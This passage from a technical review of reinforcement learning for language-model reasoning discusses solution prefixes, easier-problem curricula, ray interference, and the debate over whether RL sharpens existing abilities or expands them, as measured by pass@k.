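The prefixes helped more with 16 attempts than with one, which is what we would expect if they made new problems solvable. Fine-tuning on human solutions did badly because these solutions are very different from the model's own reasoning. The model memorised them and gave less varied answers when the fine-tuning was long, and when it was short, the model couldn't write reliably in either the human style or its own.

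The model trained on the hard problems in the table. Since the reward depends only on the final answer, some of the improvement could come from learning the answers to those particular problems. The HMMT score is better evidence because its problems were outside the training set, and it was 6.8 points higher than with plain GRPO.

### How the skill carries over to the bare problem

At test time, the model gets no prefix. Qu and colleagues explain the transfer in two steps. The example of ten choices can illustrate them. Nine of the right choices have probability 0.5 and the lost one has probability 0.01, so the model solves the problem without a prefix once in 51,200 attempts on average. If the lost choice comes third and the prefix covers the first three, the model needs only seven more right choices. It then succeeds once in 128 attempts on average, so about 6 percent of groups of eight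 attempts contain a success.

Training on these groups improves the last seven choices. If each of them reaches a probability of 0.95, the model finishes correctly from the end of the prefix 70 percent of the time. Its chance on the bare problem is now

$$0.5^2 \times 0.01 \times 0.95^7 \approx \frac{1}{573}$$

which is about 90 times better, although the lost choice itself is exactly as rare as before. Whenever the model does happen to make it, the rollout now usually earns a reward, and ordinary training can reinforce the choice.

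The second step makes the lost choice itself more likely. Reasoning models often restate and check earlier steps. When a model does this after reading a prefix, it writes the key idea in its own words, and a successful rollout reinforces those words. The model may then produce the idea without the prefix.

To test this explanation, the researchers changed the instruction to tell the model to continue without repeating or mentioning anything in the prefix. The model trained with this instruction solved more problems with the prefix, but fewer within 32 attempts without it. This is good evidence that going back over the prefix helps the transfer, but it comes from one experiment on one model, and the new instruction may have changed the model's reasoning in other ways.

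Other experiments with hints have found less transfer. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems with a hint about the physical setup in the prompt. On new problems without hints, it scored only 0.01 higher on a 0-to-1 scale than a model trained without hints (95 percent interval, −0.01 to 0.03). The runs lasted at most 60 updates, so they don't rule out a benefit from longer training.

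LatentRevise, a method from Guo and colleagues, can work on problems without a written solution because it needs only the final answer. It takes the first 80 percent of a failed rollout's reasoning and adjusts the numerical vectors that represent its tokens to make the known answer more likely and the failed ending less likely. The model then writes a new ending from the adjusted vectors. If the ending is correct, the method converts the vectors back into ordinary tokens and adds the repaired rollout to the group, so the model has a success to learn from.

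When the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained this way on problems it had failed 32 times, its average pass@1 on four mathematics tests was 22.58 percent, compared with 19.43 percent for GRPO. Its average pass@32 was 65.14 percent, compared with 62.75 percent for GRPO and 64.36 percent for the untrained model. The repaired rollouts therefore made the model more reliable, but there was little sign that it could solve more problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved more clearly at pass@32, from 46.67 percent before training to 53.51 percent after.

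### Can easier problems break the barrier?

A developer could also add easier problems and hope that the skills transfer. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found that this works where several more elaborate methods fail. In their task, a graph has one central node with several branches, and the model must write out the path from the centre to a given endpoint. The hard version has ten branches of ten nodes each, and their model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, never solved it during training.

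Four training methods succeeded on a small version of the problem, but their success rate stayed at zero on the hard version. The methods were GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, VinePPO, a third that rewards progress at each step, and a fourth that rewards the best of several attempts. The small version had three branches of three nodes, and the untrained model already solved it about 20 percent of the time.

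VinePPO failed because none of its continuations succeeded, so it got no signal. Rewarding the best of several attempts failed for a different reason. This method is meant to encourage variety, but it penalises failures very heavily when nearly every attempt fails, which led the model to repeat the same characters.

The progress rewards came from other models that could already solve the hard task, and about half of the steps earned a reward or penalty, so the model did receive a signal. Its answers still broke down into repetition. Prakash and Buvanesh think the steps that helped these stronger models did little to help the weaker one.

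Ordinary training worked once half of the examples were graphs with five branches of five nodes. Two simpler kinds of graph didn't help. With only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then commit to an answer. With branches of only two nodes, it learned to look up the endpoint directly and never needed to backtrack. Mixing all the kinds with the hard graphs also worked, so a developer doesn't have to know in advance which examples will transfer.

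Qu and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics. When they added problems that the untrained model solved about 30 percent of the time to the hard training problems, performance on the hard problems improved faster at first but levelled off below the result of training on hard problems alone. When the added problems had a 60 percent success rate, the model solved even fewer hard problems. The table shows pass@1 on the hard problems after training, with pass@16 in brackets.

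| Training problems | Without prefixes | With prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.55% (32.89%) | 15.50% (42.53%) |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.22% (23.81%) | 14.32% (38.93%) |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy | 2.24% (25.12%) | 13.98% (36.42%) |

With prefixes, the easy problems did little harm. Without prefixes, adding 1,000 easy problems raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 49.58 to 61.88 percent, probably because those problems were closer in difficulty to the AIME.

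### Ray interference

Qu and colleagues attribute the decline in performance on hard problems to *ray interference*, a term from earlier research on training one model for several tasks. On-policy training improves fastest where the model already earns rewards. A problem with a 30 percent success rate gives a learning signal in 94 percent of groups of eight attempts, compared with 4.5 percent for a problem with a 0.57 percent success rate. Easy problems therefore determine most of the updates. Because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, those updates can make the approach that a hard problem needs even less likely.

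To isolate this effect, the researchers trained on one hard problem and one easy problem at a time. Progress on the hard problem slowed a great deal when the easy problem's text had little in common with it. A closely related easy problem with about the same success rate did much less harm, though the paper is inconsistent about whether it slightly sped up learning or slowed it down. Either way, the easy problem's content mattered as well as its difficulty.

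In the larger mixtures, the curve flattened at a lower level. This fits interference better than reduced practice, which should mainly slow progress. Reduced practice may still explain part of the loss, because with 1,000 easy problems added, the hard ones make up only a fifth of the training set, and the model gets far less practice on them in a run of the same length.

### Why the two studies disagree

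A model can solve the easy and hard graphs the same way, by following a branch to its end and going back if it is the wrong one. A model that Prakash and Buvanesh trained only on easy graphs with five branches solved about 65 percent of the hard ones, so it had learned nearly the whole skill from the easy examples. Competition problems are much less alike, and one may depend on an idea that never comes up in another.

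The studies also had different baselines. In the graph task, training on hard examples alone achieved nothing, so adding easy ones couldn't make the result worse. In the mathematics experiment, the model already solved some hard problems when trained on them alone, and the easy problems competed with the hard ones.

Both studies found that a problem helps only if it exercises the right skill, since two of the three kinds of easier graph did not help. Prakash and Buvanesh leave open whether their result extends to mathematics. Yang's experiment suggests that transfer can be narrow in physics. Repeated training on 60 hard problems raised the solve rate on those problems from 10 to 28 percent, but did not change it on the other 293 hard problems.

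In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) choose problems based on what the model can currently do. They sample up to 256 answers per problem and sort the problems by how many attempts the model needs to solve each one. A stronger model then writes solutions to ten problems that took more than 32 attempts and ten that the model didn't solve. The model trains on these 20 solutions, then trains with GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. They run this cycle three times.

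Across five models and three mathematics tests, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the untrained models, whereas with plain GRPO it fell by 0.5 points. The untrained models had left 538 problems unsolved in 256 attempts (counting each model separately), and the trained models solved 226 of these. The total number of unsolved problems fell only to 350 because the trained models failed on 38 problems that the untrained ones had solved.

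The study doesn't settle whether easier problems help, because every cycle also includes solutions from a stronger model. For one of the models, Qwen3-8B, plain GRPO also had the higher pass@256 on two of the three tests.

Some of the scores are also suspiciously low. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning solved none of the 2024 AIME problems in one attempt and 16.7 percent of them in 256 attempts. This suggests that many of its answers hit a length limit before they were finished. If so, the model may have solved some of the new problems because it learned to finish in time.

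### Sharpening or expansion?

The same uncertainty affects a larger dispute over whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that were beyond the base model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) argues that reinforcement learning mostly makes the model more likely to give answers it could already produce, an effect called *sharpening*. The trained model solves more problems at pass@1, where each model gets one attempt per problem, but the base model solves more when both get hundreds of attempts. The paper reports that only 0 to 1 percent of the 2024 AIME and MATH500 problems could be solved by the trained model but not the base model, even with up to 1,024 attempts.

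*ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues, supports the opposing position, *expansion*. It reported that models learn to solve new problems if reinforcement learning continues long enough.

Both sides rely on pass@k with a large $k$, which is an imperfect measure of which problems a model can solve. A language model gives almost every answer some probability, so with enough attempts it would solve nearly anything. Pass@k mainly shows whether the chance of success per attempt is above or below roughly $1/k$. If training raises that chance from 1 in 51,200 to 1 in 100, pass@1024 goes from 2 percent to nearly 100, and the problem looks newly solved. If training raises it from 1 in 100 to 9 in 10, pass@1024 hardly moves. Whether the first case counts as expansion and the second as sharpening depends on the choice of $k$.

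Lucky guesses also count as solutions. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random would have a 64 percent chance of solving a problem within 1,024 attempts. A base model whose wrong answers vary widely gains more from luck than a trained model that keeps giving the same wrong answer, which makes sharpening look more harmful than it is.

Other errors can make expansion look larger than it is. A later success looks like a new ability if the base model failed the problem only because it was unlucky, ran out of tokens, or wrote a correct answer in a form the checker didn't recognise.

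### What the 2026 studies found

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found a clear case of sharpening. They took 29 school arithmetic problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right afterwards, judging by its single most likely answer. When they drew 64 answers per problem from the untrained model, it solved all 29 at least once, and 23.5 percent of its answers were correct.

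In a similar model, much of the early gain came from writing the answer in the format the checker expected. Another 2,000 training steps also raised accuracy measured without regard to format, from 30.0 to 40.8 percent. Short experiments may therefore miss slower improvements in reasoning.

Yang compared 20 published models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to the models they were trained from. All the starting models had already learned to reason at length. He divided each change in pass@1 into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right more often once finished, and *reach*, which is meant to capture new problems. A problem counts as unsolved if the model finishes all eight of its answers and gets every one wrong. If $U$ is the set of problems the base model leaves unsolved and $U'$ the set the trained model leaves unsolved, then

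$$\text{reach} = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_{q \in U} p_{\text{RL}}(q) - \sum_{q \in U'} p_{\text{base}}(q)\Big)$$

where $n$ is the number of problems and $p(q)$ is each model's accuracy on problem $q$. The subtraction corrects for problems that either model missed only through bad luck.

Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, which often cut the base models off, 82 percent of the change came from finishing more responses. When the base models had enough tokens to finish, most of the gain came from answering correctly more often.

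Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. For 121 of them, he drew 56 more answers per case from the base model, which then solved 87. Other cases did not recur when he sampled both models again, or came from differences in how the answer was written. After these checks, only five of the 144 cases remained in which the trained model solved a problem that the base model did not. Two of the five came from ProRL v2, which had trained for 3,000 steps, so long training may have some effect of the kind its developers describe.

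The strict definition of reach excludes problems that the base model never got right but on which it left some answers unfinished. These problems accounted for between a tenth and a third of the gain, and even with 64,000 tokens the base models solved fewer than half of the ones that the trained models got right. If these problems counted as unsolved, the reach of ProRL v2 would be 6.7 points. The main physics set also contained only problems that another 8-billion-parameter model could sometimes solve, which left fewer problems that training could make newly solvable.

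Two of the 20 models trained with help in the prompt, one with partial solutions and the other with hints. These two had the highest reach on a harder set of physics problems, up to 1.8 points. But both trained on the same problems, so the choice of problems, rather than the help, may explain their lead.

Expansion appears more clearly when training starts from a model that hasn't yet learned to reason step by step. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained trillion-parameter model. Pass@1024 rose early in training, then levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing. They conclude that training first uncovers ways of reasoning that the model rarely used, then sharpens them.

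This account would explain why both sides found evidence for their view, but the curve has other possible causes. The length limit during training started at 4,000 tokens and doubled every 800 steps until it reached 64,000, so some of the early rise may come from the model learning to write longer answers. Pass@1024 would also level off if the test had few unsolved problems left.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, varied the starting point by pretraining a model with 1 billion parameters and applying reinforcement learning to copies saved along the way. On a copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on school arithmetic from about 2 to about 18 percent, and pass@32 improved as well. Some runs from such early copies failed to improve, and the figures exclude them. When they first fine-tuned the model on written solutions,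 reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning, rather than reinforcement learning itself, limits exploration. That would help explain Yang's results, since all of his base models had been through similar fine-tuning. But the evidence stops at 32 attempts, and Yue and co-authors saw the base model overtake the RL-trained one only at much larger numbers. A model that solves 2 percent of problems per attempt also has much more room to improve at pass@32 than a strong one.

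### How rare is too rare?

For training, whether a correct answer turns up in the rollouts matters more than whether one is possible in principle. Suppose a run visits each problem 20 times and samples eight rollouts per visit, for a total of 160 rollouts per problem. The table shows the model's chance of finding at least one correct answer, and how that chance changes if a method doubles the probability of success per rollout.

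| Chance per rollout | At least one success in 160 | After doubling the chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 96% |
| 0.1% | 15% | 27% |
| 0.001% | 0.16% | 0.32% |

Doubling a 0.1 percent chance of success turns a good number of unsolved problems into ones the model can learn from, but doubling a 0.001 percent chance makes practically no difference. Methods that protect rare tokens or strengthen rare successes are therefore most useful in the upper rows. When Tang, Cao and colleagues compared training algorithms on a 104-billion-parameter model, the two that give rare tokens more influence (one of which is DAPO) reduced the share of groups with no success much faster than GRPO did, but they were also less stable.

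On problems the model almost never solves, training has few successes to reinforce. A method such as Lp-Reg can't protect a token that the model never samples, and adding randomness everywhere mostly produces useless tokens. The model needs something its rollouts on these problems don't provide, such as a solution prefix, the correct answer, or practice on an easier problem that uses the same skill.

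Qu and colleagues expect prefixes to fail too when the model lacks the knowledge a problem requires, because it couldn't make use of the start of the solution. In that case, pretraining may matter more than anything done later. Bansal and colleagues saw only modest gains when they trained a 1-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to its pretraining increased those gains substantially, but making the model four times larger hardly changed them.
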